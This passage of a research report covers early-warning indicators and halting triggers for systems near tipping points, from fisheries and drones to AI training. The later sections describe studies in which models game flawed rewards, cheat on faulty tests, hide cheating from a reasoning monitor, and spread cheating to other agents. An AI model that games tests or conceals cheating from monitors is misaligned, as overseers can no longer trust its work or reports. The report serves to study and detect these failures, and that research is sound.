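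Evidence from outside grid worlds is still limited. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) describes these measures as hard to apply to advanced agents because they require a fully observable environment. A simpler penalty has had some success with language-model agents. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents could do favours for one team that damaged the work of an absent team. Penalizing harmful favours reduced the share of risky favours that did harm from 43.9 to 24.1 percent. The share of favours the agents granted also fell, from 77.5 to 70.5 percent, so part of the gain came from helping less.

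### Charges, limits and halts

An operator can intervene earlier in the chain from action to harm.

| Control | What it responds to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on reported damage | Harm already done | Swings or reacts slowly when reports are late |
| Charge for using up the stock | Depletion as it happens | Needs good stock estimates and the right price |
| Penalty on a leading indicator | Early signs of weakening | The program may learn to lower the indicator without reducing the harm |
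| Hard limit on the driver | The planned action | May be too high or go out of date |
| Halt | An alarm | Needs more lead time than stopping time |

Charging for depletion removes much of the delay. In the harvest model, raising c from 2.6 to 2.7 initially increases the catch by 0.096 per time unit, and the stock begins to shrink at the same rate. The charge therefore takes effect immediately, whereas the lasting catch collapses only much later.

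The charge for each fish lost from the stock has to rise as the stock nears the dividing point. If the charge were half the value of a caught fish at every stock size, the program would still profit at first from raising c, and it would pay only 2.3 for the whole collapse from 5.00 to 0.42. The fishery would then lose about that much in each time unit, because the lasting catch would have fallen by 2.1.

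A penalty on a leading indicator also acts earlier, but a larger penalty is not necessarily safer. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) adds a penalty predicted from a memory of past experience, because programs tend to underestimate danger. This worked better than adding a fixed amount everywhere. Violations were more frequent with a fixed addition of 5 than with 3.

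A hard limit doesn't depend on the program weighing costs against rewards. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes shields and action masks among the methods of safe reinforcement learning. An action mask removes forbidden actions from the program's choices, and a shield checks each action before the program carries it out. Once someone has set a cap on c, it works without damage reports, although the safe value can change later, as it did for western Baltic cod.

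### When a limit beats a price

The economist Martin Weitzman compared the two approaches for regulators who don't know exactly how much restraint will cost. A regulator can either set a price and let producers decide how much to produce, or set the quantity directly. With complete knowledge, both lead to the same result. Under uncertainty, Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, derived the advantage of the price as approximately

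Δ = σ²·(B″ + C″)/(2·C″²)

In the fishery, B is the benefit of restraint and C is its cost in forgone catch. C″ is positive and measures how quickly the cost of each further cut rises. B″ is negative and measures how quickly the benefit of each further cut falls. σ² measures the uncertainty about the cost of a further cut. A limit is better when the benefits curve more sharply than the costs, because Δ is then negative.

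Near a critical transition, the benefits of restraint follow almost a step function, because slightly less restraint can mean losing the whole stock. Weitzman wrote that with such benefits, a regulator must not miss the target even slightly. The formula only approximates smooth curves, so its figure is unreliable at a threshold, but the direction of the argument is clear.

The cost of restraint is also nearly constant for the harvested stock, which is the other feature that makes prices risky. Suppose the operator wants c = 2 and charges the program for each unit of harvest pressure. If fish sell for 1 each, a charge of 0.961 makes c = 2 the most profitable choice in the long run. If the price of fish then rises by 13 percent, the most profitable choice becomes 2.5, more than four-fifths of the way from 2 to the threshold. If the price of fish instead falls by 3 percent, the program stops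 fishing. A hard limit of c = 2 keeps the pressure at 2 in both cases.

Weitzman's argument no longer applies if the regulator can adjust the price continuously and producers respond at once. A multiplier is meant to adjust the price in this way. It works when damage reports are prompt, but when they are late, the operator faces a wrong price for some time, and the choice between a price and a limit matters again.

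Prices have advantages where no threshold is near. When damage depends on an accumulated stock, such as greenhouse gases, one year's emissions change the total only slightly, so each further cut brings nearly the same benefit. Newell and Pizer, in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, estimated that a price on greenhouse gases would bring several times the expected net benefit of a quantity limit. Jensen and Vestergaard (2003), in *Prices versus Quantities in Fisheries Models*, found that taxes are likely to outperform tradable quotas in some schooling fisheries if the marginal cost curve is steeper than the marginal benefit curve. They warned that Weitzman's analysis might not hold where boats must search for fish.

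Prices also become more attractive when many independent producers share the work, because those that can cut back cheaply do most of the cutting. This advantage would shrink if the producers were copies of the same program, because their costs would tend to rise and fall together, and in Weitzman's model they would then behave like a single producer.

An operator can penalize harvest pressure at all levels and also set a hard limit well below the threshold. The penalty encourages restraint in ordinary conditions, and the limit still caps harvest pressure when fish prices jump or the penalty is set wrong. If the threshold moves below the limit, neither protects the stock, and the operator needs an alarm and a halt that does not depend on the program's expected earnings.

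## Reading the signal when a controller is suppressing it

A controller measures a system and acts to keep it near a target, as an autopilot does with an aircraft. If it works well, it removes the fluctuations that variance and autocorrelation measure. A controlled system can therefore look stable while losing resilience.

Suppose the managers of the harvested stock respond to every deviation from its usual level. For each missing fish they lower the catch by one fish per time unit, and for each extra fish they raise it by one. Deviations then shrink at a rate of |λ| + 1 instead of |λ|. If the managers respond at once and make no survey errors, the indicators change like this:

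| Harvest pressure c | Variance relative to c = 1, uncorrected | Variance relative to c = 1, corrected | Autocorrelation, uncorrected | Autocorrelation, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| 2.5 | 4.1 | 1.5 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 2.6 | 20 | 1.7 | 0.96 | 0.35 |

An alarm set at 50 percent above the starting variance would sound when c reached about 2.5, compared with 1.88 without the corrections. The corrected stock is more stable, but only while the managers can keep correcting it. If they stop at c = 2.6, a 9 percent dip is enough to make the stock collapse.

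### Steadier years and earlier collapse

Some ways of reducing variation bring a collapse closer as well as hiding its approach. In *Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems* (2015), Carpenter, Brock and colleagues simulated a lake, a fish population and a rangeland, with and without a manager who evens out variation over a few years. Evening out the variation made all three more likely to collapse.

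The lake model represents Lake Mendota in Wisconsin. Its water stays clear while phosphorus inputs are below 1.47 grams per square metre a year, and above 1.84 it turns murky and stays murky. In the simulation, the operator of a sewage plant slightly raised or lowered the inputs to counter recent shocks. Water quality then varied less over periods of up to about six years but more over longer periods, and the lake left its clear state at lower phosphorus inputs.

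Slow fluctuations are more dangerous because a long run of bad years can carry a system across its dividing point, while a good year soon offsets a single bad one. They also do more damage near the threshold. The clustering of bad years that raised the harvested stock's variance by a third at c = 1 would raise it by two-thirds at c = 2.5, closer to the threshold.

Engineers call this trade-off the waterbed effect. Under Bode's law, reducing a linear control system's variance at some frequencies raises it at others. The corrections in the table above avoid the effect only because they are instantaneous, whereas real managers always react with some delay. Ecosystems are nonlinear, and Carpenter and colleagues note that no equally complete theory exists for them.

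In the fish model, the population collapsed at a lower harvest level when the manager smoothed either the environmental shocks or the catch. On the rangeland, the manager cleared woody plants to keep the amount of grass steady. Without this smoothing, grass declined gradually as cattle numbers rose and then levelled off, but with it, the grass disappeared at a lower cattle density and woody plants took over. A manager who instead allowed more variation from year to year kept the grass plentiful at every cattle density in the simulation.

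These results are not a reason to avoid all control. Boats that land a constant catch take a larger share of the stock when the stock is low, so a steady catch is a dangerous target. The managers in the first example instead let the catch vary to keep the stock steady. *Should I stay or should I go?*, which models hunter-gatherers who move between habitats, also found a trade-off between reducing variance and staying within safe limits.

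Carpenter and colleagues add that variance loses its value as an indicator of resilience when managers deliberately control it. They measured when their simulated systems collapsed, not how well an alarm worked, but the first example shows how much of that value can be lost.

### When people respond to the damage

People who depend on an ecosystem can act as its controller without planning to. Bauch and colleagues modelled this in 2016 with data from old-growth forests in Oregon. In their model, as the forest became scarcer, more people supported conservation and harvesting fell. Farahbakhsh, Bauch and Anand (2024) report in *Tipping points in coupled human–environment system models* that the warning signals in forest cover were weaker than in a similar model without human responses, probably because people's responses dampened the variation in the forest.

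The signals were also ambiguous. *Network resilience* (2020), a review that discusses the forest model, notes that they could precede either collapse or lasting preservation. People could also keep the forest permanently close to its threshold by relaxing when it seemed safe and acting only when it was in danger. An alarm in such a forest might sound for decades without a collapse, and it would be hard to classify as true or false.

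A stronger response to scarcity doesn't necessarily help. *Modelling coupled human–environment complexity for the future of the biosphere* (Farahbakhsh, Bauch and Anand, 2022) describes forest models in which people harvest heavily until the forest is nearly gone, then cut back until it recovers. Each swing takes the forest close to collapse again. A penalty that responds to late damage reports swings in a similar way.

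Data about the people may give a better warning. Farahbakhsh and colleagues report in the 2024 review that, in the few models where researchers compared human and environmental signals, only the human ones were reliable. These came from the share of people who support conservation, harvesters' average profits, and the catch per unit of effort. Catch per unit of effort can be useful even though high catch rates hid the decline of Newfoundland's cod, because the indicator uses fluctuations in the catch rate, which can change while the average stays high.

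Farahbakhsh and colleagues suggest that the clearest signal may come from whatever the driver affects most directly, which in these models is human behaviour. When researchers added predators to a lake in an experiment, species that interacted directly with the predators gave earlier signals than the others, which supports this idea. But the comparisons between human and environmental data all come from simulations. Real opinion surveys are often too infrequent for the indicators, and social media posts may not represent the population.

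### Monitoring the controller's effort

The engineering solution is to monitor the controller's actions as well as their results. In the harvest model, suppose managers keep the stock at 7.32, its healthy level at c = 2, by releasing fish from a hatchery. As c rises, the stock stays at 7.32 and recovers from small disturbances as fast as before, so surveys and indicators give no warning. But the releases rise from zero at c = 2 to 0.49 per time unit at c = 2.5 and 0.69 at c = 2.7, where they equal about a quarter of the catch. At c = 2.7 the system is past the threshold, and the stock collapses to 0.42 if the hatchery closes.

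A rising average effort shows that a system increasingly depends on its controller. Fluctuations in the effort can also show that the controller itself is about to make the system unstable. A controller that acts through a slow motor or relies on late measurements can push in the wrong direction and amplify the deviations it should remove. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (Van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues, 2025) simulated a weight on a spring whose controller acted through a slightly slow motor. The weight became unstable when the controller's strength passed 4.59, but autocorrelation had already risen as the strength increased from 0.5 to 3.

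### Drones with damaged propellers

Their main experiment, which later appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, used a small four-rotor drone that flew itself with software called INDIFlight. A damaged propeller vibrates, the vibrations distort the readings from the motion sensors, and the software overcorrects. At 30 percent damage to one propeller, the drone consistently shot upwards out of control. At 15 percent this happened occasionally, in demanding conditions. At 10 percent the drone followed its planned path almost as closely as an undamaged one, so the problem wasn't apparent from its flight performance.

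The researchers completed 247 drone flights of about a minute each: 50 with undamaged propellers, 105 with 10 percent damage to one propeller, and 92 with 15 percent. The drone hovered, flew in circles or moved between the corners of an imaginary box, sometimes in the wind from a large fan. They recorded the speed of each rotor, which reflects both the controller's commands and the motors' response. They subtracted a very short moving average from the speeds, computed autocorrelation over a sliding window of 0.6 seconds, and took the median for each rotor in each flight.

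They compared the damaged and healthy flights using the probability of superiority, which equals the AUC, so a value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Damaged propeller | 10% damage | 15% damage |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Front | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Rear | 0.64 | 0.83 |

The increase was statistically significant in every case except 10 percent damage to a front propeller. Rear damage probably has a larger effect because the battery sits at the back, so the rear rotors have to work harder.

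The real difference between damaged and healthy drones may be larger than these figures indicate. All 247 flights ended without a crash, and the researchers could not complete some planned flights at 15 percent damage because the drone kept flying away, so the data leave out the least stable flights. The confidence intervals are also probably too narrow. The interval for the 0.76, for example, is 0.72 to 0.80, but that calculation treats the four rotors of one drone as independent, although they share the same wind and controller.

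A second drone, running different software, tolerated much more damage than the first and could still hover with 55 percent damage. Its autocorrelation also rose with damage in 120 hovering flights with a human pilot. The indicator therefore reflects the stability of the drone and its controller together, and the same damage can be dangerous with one controller and harmless with another.

### What the overlap means for false alarms

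A probability of superiority of 0.76 leaves a large overlap between damaged and healthy flights. The paper also reports the typical increase in autocorrelation, which at 15 percent damage was 1.14 times the width of the middle half of the healthy values. If both groups follow bell curves, the two figures together imply that the damaged values are spread about twice as widely as the healthy ones. An alarm based on one rotor's median over a one-minute flight would then perform roughly like this:

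| Damage | Caught at 5% false alarms | Caught at 10% false alarms | False alarms if the cut-off catches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 21% | 74% |
| 15% | 48% | 55% | 54% |

At 10 percent damage the alarm is barely useful. At 15 percent it detects nearly half of the damaged drones and flags few healthy ones, but detecting most of the damaged drones would mean stopping more than half of the healthy ones. If 2 percent of readings came from drones with 15 percent damage, about one in six alarms at the 5 percent cut-off would be true.

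A better alarm is probably possible with the same data. Most of the increase came from the damaged rotor, and the figures above combine it with three healthy ones. An alarm could use the highest reading among the four rotors, but each flight would then have four chances of a false alarm. With a false alarm rate of 5 percent per rotor and independent errors, the alarm would stop about 19 percent of healthy flights. Keeping the rate for the whole drone at 5 percent would require a rate of about 1.3 percent per rotor.

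Different manoeuvres also account for some of the spread, so it might help to compare each drone with its own earlier flights on the same route. A false alarm does little harm if it only means that someone inspects the propellers between flights. Van Beers and colleagues suggest using warnings this way, to prompt operators to stop the system for inspection and maintenance.

### Choosing the signal, the filter and the window

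The first study chose its filter and window largely by trial and error. In September 2026, van Beers, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems*, proposed rules for choosing them:

1. Measure the controller's commands or the response of the motors that carry them out, because instability is likely to show there.
2. Subtract a moving average of D measurements to remove normal steering. D should be at most Fs/(4·Fm), where Fs is the number of measurements per second and Fm is the frequency that separates normal steering from the faster activity of interest.
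3. Compute autocorrelation over a window of at least 8D measurements. A longer window shows lasting changes, and a shorter one picks up brief ones.

For a drone that takes 500 measurements a second and has an Fm of about 20 per second, D is 6 and the window is 48 measurements, or about a tenth of a second. The filter also removes slow instabilities, though a longer window can recover some of that information.

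The researchers tested the rules on a simulated pendulum that stands upright on a cart, which the controller moves back and forth to keep the pendulum from falling. They multiplied the force that tips the pendulum over by a factor d and ran 100 simulations at each value of d.

| Tipping factor d | Median autocorrelation | Average error in angle (radians) | Runs in which the pendulum fell |
|---|---|---|---|
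| 1.0 (normal) | 0.74 | 0.0024 | 0% |
| 2.0 | 0.79 | 0.0028 | 0% |
| 2.5 | 0.83 | 0.0103 | 0% |
| 3.0 | not reported | 0.544 | 98% |

At d = 2, the pendulum was almost as steady as usual, but the autocorrelation of the force on the cart had already risen. By d = 2.5, the error in the angle had quadrupled, so someone watching only the pendulum would also have noticed a problem, but later than someone watching the indicator.

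In another test, the researchers made the cart lighter, which makes the pendulum harder to control. Autocorrelation rose from 0.71 with a 2-kilogram cart to 0.79 with a 0.2-kilogram cart, at which point one run in 100 failed. With a 0.1-kilogram cart, every run failed. So an autocorrelation of 0.79 occurred both in a pendulum that could withstand a further increase in the tipping force and in one that was starting to fail. The median autocorrelation did not get close to 1 in either test before most runs failed, so an alarm set at 0.9 would probably have come too late. These results illustrate a limit the researchers state in the first study, that the indicator does not show how far away failure is.

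### Whether an easy test reveals the danger

Checking a drone while it hovers would avoid the risk of a difficult manoeuvre. In simulations, a drone could still hover when one rotor lost up to 90 percent of its thrust, but with an 80 percent loss it lost control in every attempt to fly a figure of eight. Autocorrelation had already risen while it hovered.

The real flights were less reassuring. The researchers cut propeller blades to reduce thrust by about 14.5 or 21.5 percent, then made five hovering flights and five figure-of-eight flights at each level. With the larger loss, autocorrelation during hovering was clearly higher than in a healthy drone, and three of the five figure-of-eight flights ended in a crash. With the smaller loss, autocorrelation differed from a healthy drone's only in the figure-of-eight flights, which the drone completed. A hovering test would therefore have detected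 the larger loss but missed the smaller one, even though it also reduced the drone's safety margin.

An indicator used as a halting trigger has to cover the conditions in which the process will run, because a stable reading at low load is weak evidence about behavior at full load.

### Forecasts less than a second ahead

The damage experiments compare whole flights, whereas *Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors* (van Beers, Solanki and colleagues, July 2026) tried to predict when a drone would lose control. The researchers collected most of their data by spinning drones at up to 2,000 degrees a second until the drones became unstable, and defined loss of control as tilting past 90 degrees.

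Their method compares recent autocorrelation values with those from normal flight and those expected at loss of control, then estimates which they resemble more. It does this over several windows of different lengths at once. The shorter windows respond first, and the delay before the next one responds helps estimate how much time is left. The method doesn't need crash records. On one drone, assuming that autocorrelation lies between 0.9 and 1 at loss of control worked almost as well as using real crash data, although the warnings came slightly later.

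| Drone | Losses of control detected | Normal flights without a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| CineGo | 34 of 34 | 9 of 11 |
| DataCan75 | 48 of 49 | 5 of 6 |
| DamselFly | 4 of 4 | 12 of 13 |
| SuperKnight5 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 1 |

Altogether, the method detected 90 of 91 losses of control and raised false alarms in five of 31 normal flights, or 16 percent. With so few normal flights, the true false alarm rate could plausibly be from about 5 to 34 percent. The DamselFly is probably the fairest test, because the researchers set the detection thresholds on another drone, although they did adjust the filter and the autocorrelation window. It had one false alarm in 13 flights. Even at that rate, a drone that made ten flights a day would have at least one false alarm on more than half of days. The false alarm on the SuperKnight5 came during rotor oscillations that often led to loss of control on that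 drone, so a pilot might have welcomed it.

These detection rates are much better than those for damaged propellers, but the warnings come at most 0.9 seconds ahead, and on the DataCan75 they averaged about 0.44 seconds. That is enough time for software that updates its commands thousands of times a second, but not for a person. The type of halt also matters, since switching off the motors would make the drone fall. The method doesn't identify the cause of the instability or choose a response. An operator could use both kinds of warning by inspecting the drone when autocorrelation rises over several flights and having software change the manoeuvre when autocorrelation approaches 1.

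### A healthy baseline

All these methods compare a system with its normal behaviour. If a drone is already close to instability when someone records the baseline, it may fail before autocorrelation rises noticeably. In the first study, the drone's rear left motor ran 5 °C warmer than the others before the researchers cut any propellers, which suggests the "healthy" flights already included a fault. New control software can also change the normal values, so an operator should record a new baseline after every update.

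A baseline does not help against sudden faults. If the drone loses a propeller or hits a wall, it becomes unstable at once, and van Beers and colleagues exclude such cases from their method. An operator needs separate protection against these faults, such as a controller that can land the drone after it loses a rotor.

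## Abrupt change in learning systems and among AI agents

A learning program can fail by getting better at earning a reward that no longer matches what its designers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. The usefulness of a halting trigger depends on whether the failure is abrupt, whether warning signs precede it, and whether stopping the program would help.

An early study, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), found abrupt failures but little warning of them. It tested AI models trained on nine flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, a COVID response, insulin dosing and an Atari game. As the models became more capable, their performance on the intended goal (the true reward) fell in five of the nine cases and fell sharply in four. In one traffic simulation, the flawed reward was the average speed of all cars. Small models merged their car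 onto the highway, while larger ones stopped it on the ramp so that the other cars never had to slow down.

These abrupt drops appear between models of different sizes, each trained separately, so there is no record of one system approaching a threshold over time. The flawed and true rewards also remained positively correlated in most cases, so checking their correlation would have given false reassurance. Pan and colleagues tested three detectors that compare a program's actions with those of a trusted smaller model. Their AUC ranged from 0.45 to 0.89, and each detector scored below 0.6 on at least one of five tasks.

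### Stopping before the true reward can fall

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule that does not depend on a warning sign. Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. Every policy is then a point in a many-sided solid, and every reward is a direction in which policies score higher on that reward. Training on a flawed reward, the proxy, moves the policy in the proxy's direction. The true reward also rises if its direction is less than 90° from the proxy's. When the policy reaches a wall of the solid, it has to move along the wall, and this new direction may lower the true reward.

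Suppose the policy moves at an angle φ to the proxy reward, and the angle between the true reward and the proxy is at most θ. The proxy rises at cos(φ) times its fastest possible rate. In the worst case, the true reward is at an angle of φ + θ to the policy's direction of travel, so it is certain to rise only while φ + θ is below 90°, or equivalently while cos(φ) > sin(θ). Training should therefore stop when the proxy's gain per unit of change in the policy falls below sin(θ) times its fastest possible rate.

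| Largest possible angle θ between proxy and true reward | Stop when the proxy's gain falls below this share of its fastest rate |
|---|---|
| 10° | 17% |
| 30° | 50% |
| 45° | 71% |
| 60° | 87% |

Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 experiments in small simulated worlds. In 19.3 percent of them, the true reward first rose and then fell as training pressure increased. The rule prevented the fall every time, but it also lost an average of 10 to 44 percent of the true reward, depending on the size and type of world. The rule stops training as soon as any true reward within the angle θ would fall, even though most of the others would still be rising.

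The guarantee also depends on θ. If the operator sets it too low, the program may do as badly as it would without the rule. The rule suits cases where a fall in the true reward would be much worse than a mediocre result, and where someone can estimate how wrong the proxy might be.

### Training runs that go wrong partway

Newer studies follow single training runs over time, which makes it possible to look for warnings. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on incomplete tests that it could cheat. At intervals they showed the model a fixed set of cheating solutions and asked whether each one solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and why. The probe score was the share of solutions for which the model answered all three questions correctly.

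The probe score passed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before cheating became sustained. But the model's results on the complete tests had already been falling since about step 100. The researchers call the 0.35 cut-off descriptive, so the 40-step lead is not a test of an alarm set in advance. The score did help predict cheating, though. Among checkpoints with less than 5 percent cheating, the cheating rate 20 steps later was 5 percent where the score was low and 37 percent where it was high.

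Correcting the reward reduced cheating quickly but did not fully undo the effect of the earlier training. When the researchers switched to the complete tests at about step 180, cheating fell from 40 to 6 percent within 20 steps. After 80 steps they restored the flawed reward, and cheating became sustained again in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The probe score stayed near 0.73 throughout, so an alarm based on it would have kept sounding while the model behaved well.

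The timing of such failures varies even between identical runs. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 training runs and defined onset as the first step at which a model cheated in at least half of its attempts. Models that cheated more at the start did not necessarily reach onset sooner. A simulator fitted to ten runs of a small model predicted the median onset for a larger one with an average error of 11 percent, compared with 24 percent for an estimate from five real runs of the larger model. An operator could use such a forecast to set the length of training in advance instead of waiting for an alarm.

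The best evidence on when to intervene comes from *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026). Language-model agents did household tasks in a text game and earned a small bonus for predicting what they would observe next. The training method compares several attempts at a task and divides the differences in score by their spread. When every attempt fails, the scores may differ mainly in the bonus, and the division magnifies even small differences. The agents learned to stay where everything was predictable, and ended up making perfect predictions but completing no tasks.

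A 4-billion-parameter model's success rate peaked at 34 percent at step 25, began to fall around step 45 and reached zero at step 85. Withdrawing the bonus during the early period of gains prevented collapse in one run, which finished at 40 percent. A slower withdrawal came too late to prevent collapse, and nothing Wang tried revived a collapsed run.

Wang also built an alarm that sounds when the agent's choices have become less varied, its predictions are at least 95 percent correct, and its attempts last nearly the maximum time. With cut-offs taken from four collapses, the alarm gave warning of three others 73, 53 and 13 steps ahead. It raised at most one false alarm in 11 healthy runs, but the sample is so small that the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 41 percent. The 13-step warning may have come too late, since in the run above the decline began 40 steps before success reached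 zero.

These signs differ from those of critical slowing down, and some are the opposite. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, reports that most failed runs show signs 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks. One sign is that the spread of rewards shrinks towards zero, which an alarm triggered by rising variance would miss. The guide's claim covers only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often healthy runs look the same.

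A late alarm can still be useful in training because engineers can return to a saved copy of the model. *EvalStop* (2026) describes a system that stops a run after several consecutive drops in an evaluation score and keeps the best version. It caught 99 percent of the runs with reward hacking and stopped 1.5 percent of the others. At those rates, if 2 percent of runs involved reward hacking, about 57 percent of the system's halts would be justified. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) also reports that stopping on a detector's signal improved the final model more than penalizing drift from the original model did. Neither result applies to a process that has already caused real-world harm when the score drops.

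### Training against the alarm

An indicator can itself become a flawed reward. Suppose the harvesting software loses reward whenever the variance of the stock passes a limit. It could fish less, or keep fishing at c = 2.6 and hold the variance down by correcting every small deviation. The second option earns more but leaves the stock as close to collapse as before.

Something similar happened with language models in a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, which Vaid (2026) recounts in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. The experiment used a monitor that detected cheating from a model's written reasoning. When the researchers made the monitor part of the reward, models under strong optimization kept cheating but wrote reasoning that concealed it. Pan and colleagues had warned that programs would optimize against detectors used in this way.

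Even when the indicator is left out of the reward, a program has an incentive to prevent the alarm if a halt cuts off its reward and it keeps learning from the halted episodes. An operator can reduce this incentive by excluding those episodes from training, and can check the alarm against a second indicator that never affects training.

### Language models sharing a fishery

In GovSim, a 2024 simulation of a shared resource, five language-model agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes. Each month they choose their catches, and the remaining fish then double, up to that limit. The fishery collapses if the stock falls below 5 tonnes, and a run lasts 12 months. Even the best model kept the resource alive in an average of fewer than 54 percent of runs across this fishery and GovSim's pasture and pollution scenarios.

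The collapse is abrupt. A full lake can supply 50 tonnes a month forever, but if the agents take 55, the stock at the start of each month falls from 100 tonnes to 90, 70 and then 30, and the fourth catch empties the lake.

Slowing recovery cannot serve as a warning of this collapse, because the stock's limit of 100 tonnes hides the slowing. At a monthly catch of 45 tonnes, the stock makes up an accidental loss of 5 tonnes by the next month, and at a catch of 49 it makes up a loss of 1 tonne just as fast. Only the largest loss it can survive shrinks, from just under 10 tonnes to just under 2. Even if the slowing were visible, twelve monthly values would be too few to detect it with a sliding window.

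A direct check works much better. An operator can compare the total planned catch with half the current stock before anyone fishes. A halt would work until very late, since two months without fishing bring the stock from 30 tonnes back to 100. But it has to come before the fourth catch, because that catch takes all the remaining fish.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Vaid's own experiments, published in November 2026, gave agents programming problems with one wrong test, which correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. Of the agents working alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

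Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the previous work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. On the first problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. Overall, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of those without one.

The planted cheater did not cause all of the cheating. It had only six neighbours, but about 21 of the 191 other agents (11 percent) cheated, some without seeing anyone else do it. In a separate experiment, seeing honest teammates fail the test was enough to make 14 percent of agents cheat. The type of problem also mattered, as no agent cheated in 3,055 attempts at a second problem.

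Contagion is a candidate for threshold behaviour because an outbreak grows only if each cheater leads to more than one new cheater. Suppose each agent sees six others, chosen at random every round, and cheats with a fixed probability if at least one of them cheated. A simple calculation gives these results:

| Chance of cheating after seeing a cheat | New cheaters per cheater at the start | Lasting share of cheaters |
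|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 | 0% |
| 20% | 1.2 | 7% |
| 30% | 1.8 | 24% |
| 44% | 2.6 | 42% |

Small outbreaks would fade more slowly as the system approached a threshold at about 17 percent, but above it the lasting share of cheating agents rises gradually from zero, without a jump or hysteresis. An abrupt shift would require agents who cheat only after seeing several cheats. If agents cheated 80 percent of the time, but only after seeing at least two cheats, an outbreak below about 11 percent of agents would die out and a larger one would spread to about 80 percent.

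Vaid's data look more like the gradual case, because the first cheat had most of the effect:

| Accepted cheats in the record | gpt-5.6-luna | gpt-4.1 | gpt-5.6-terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| 1 | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| 3 | 100% | 94% | 68% |

The experiments did not test for a threshold or a precursor. To do so, researchers would have to gradually change something that affects copying, such as the number of neighbours, over many rounds. They would then have to reverse the change to see whether cheating falls back at the same point.

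The results give more evidence on how to stop the spread. Rejecting bad work was not enough, since an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record copied the approach. Warnings from honest agents kept cheating in the networks at 12 percent instead of 30 percent. In teams, a warning worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. After acceptance, 82 percent of agents still cheated despite the warning, compared with 20 percent when the same cheat carried no label.

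Replacing the agents may also help. Agents cheated on a new problem 70 percent of the time if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 percent if they had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 percent. A halt that clears the shared record and restarts with fresh agents therefore looks promising, but Vaid did not test whether removing a cheat from the record stops cheating from spreading.

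### Drawings that replace one another

Far better data on precursors exist for people. In r/place, a game on Reddit, millions of players share a canvas and each can recolour one pixel every five minutes. Groups draw pictures and defend them against others. In *Interpretable Early Warnings using Machine Learning in an Online Game-experiment*, Falmagne, Stephenson and Levin (2025) studied thousands of these pictures. They counted a transition when more than 35 percent of a picture's pixels differed from its usual image and this share was at least six times its recent average.

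Researchers trained a program on 1.53 million moments from the 2022 game, using measures such as variance, the speed at which players repaired damage, and the number of active users. It detected half of the transitions due within 20 minutes, with a false positive rate of 3.7 percent. It did much better than variance, the best of the standard indicators. Its performance on the 2023 game was only slightly worse than on the 2022 game.

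The false positive rate applies to each five-minute step, so a picture that is never in danger would still get about 11 false alarms a day, though many would be consecutive. If 2 percent of steps came shortly before a transition, about 22 percent of the alarms would be true. For 27 percent of transitions, the predictions were no better than chance. Many of the transitions were probably coordinated attacks, which resemble a sudden shock more than a slow loss of stability.

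Each defender can make about four moves in twenty minutes. A large group could repair a lot in that time, but nobody tested whether a warning would have saved a picture.

### Is model collapse a critical transition?

Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety in models trained on the output of earlier models. Truong and Truong (2025), in *Entropy Collapse*, describe it as an abrupt transition that the usual indicators cannot detect in advance. In their equation, each generation learns from the previous one's output, mixed with a share β of outside data. A lower sampling temperature T makes a model favour its most likely words more strongly, and variety collapses when T falls below 1 − β. A small network with a vocabulary of 50 words showed the predicted jump and hysteresis, but its threshold differed from the predicted value by about 15 percent.

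The claim that there is no warning does not follow from the equation. Truong and Truong argue that slowing recovery does not precede discontinuous jumps, but the harvested stock also jumps, and its recovery slows first. In their equation, a small deviation in how often a word appears is multiplied by (1 − β)/T in each generation. With 10 percent outside data, this gives:

| Temperature T | Share of a deviation left after one generation | Generations for a deviation to halve |
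|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 45% | 0.9 |
| 1.0 | 90% | 6.6 |
| 0.95 | 95% | 13 |
| 0.91 | 99% | 63 |

Recovery slows a great deal before the threshold at 0.9, but a lack of data makes this slowing hard to use as a warning in practice. Truong and Truong estimate that the best-known experiments on model collapse were past the threshold from the start, so there was no slow approach to detect, and variety collapsed within five to nine generations. The equation also treats a state in which every word is equally likely as healthy, although a language model in that state would be useless.

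Developers would do better with a fixed limit than with an alarm. If the equation is roughly right, the share of outside data has to stay above 1 − T, where T is the temperature. At a temperature of 0.8, that is 20 percent. Adding data after the collapse may not restore the lost variety.

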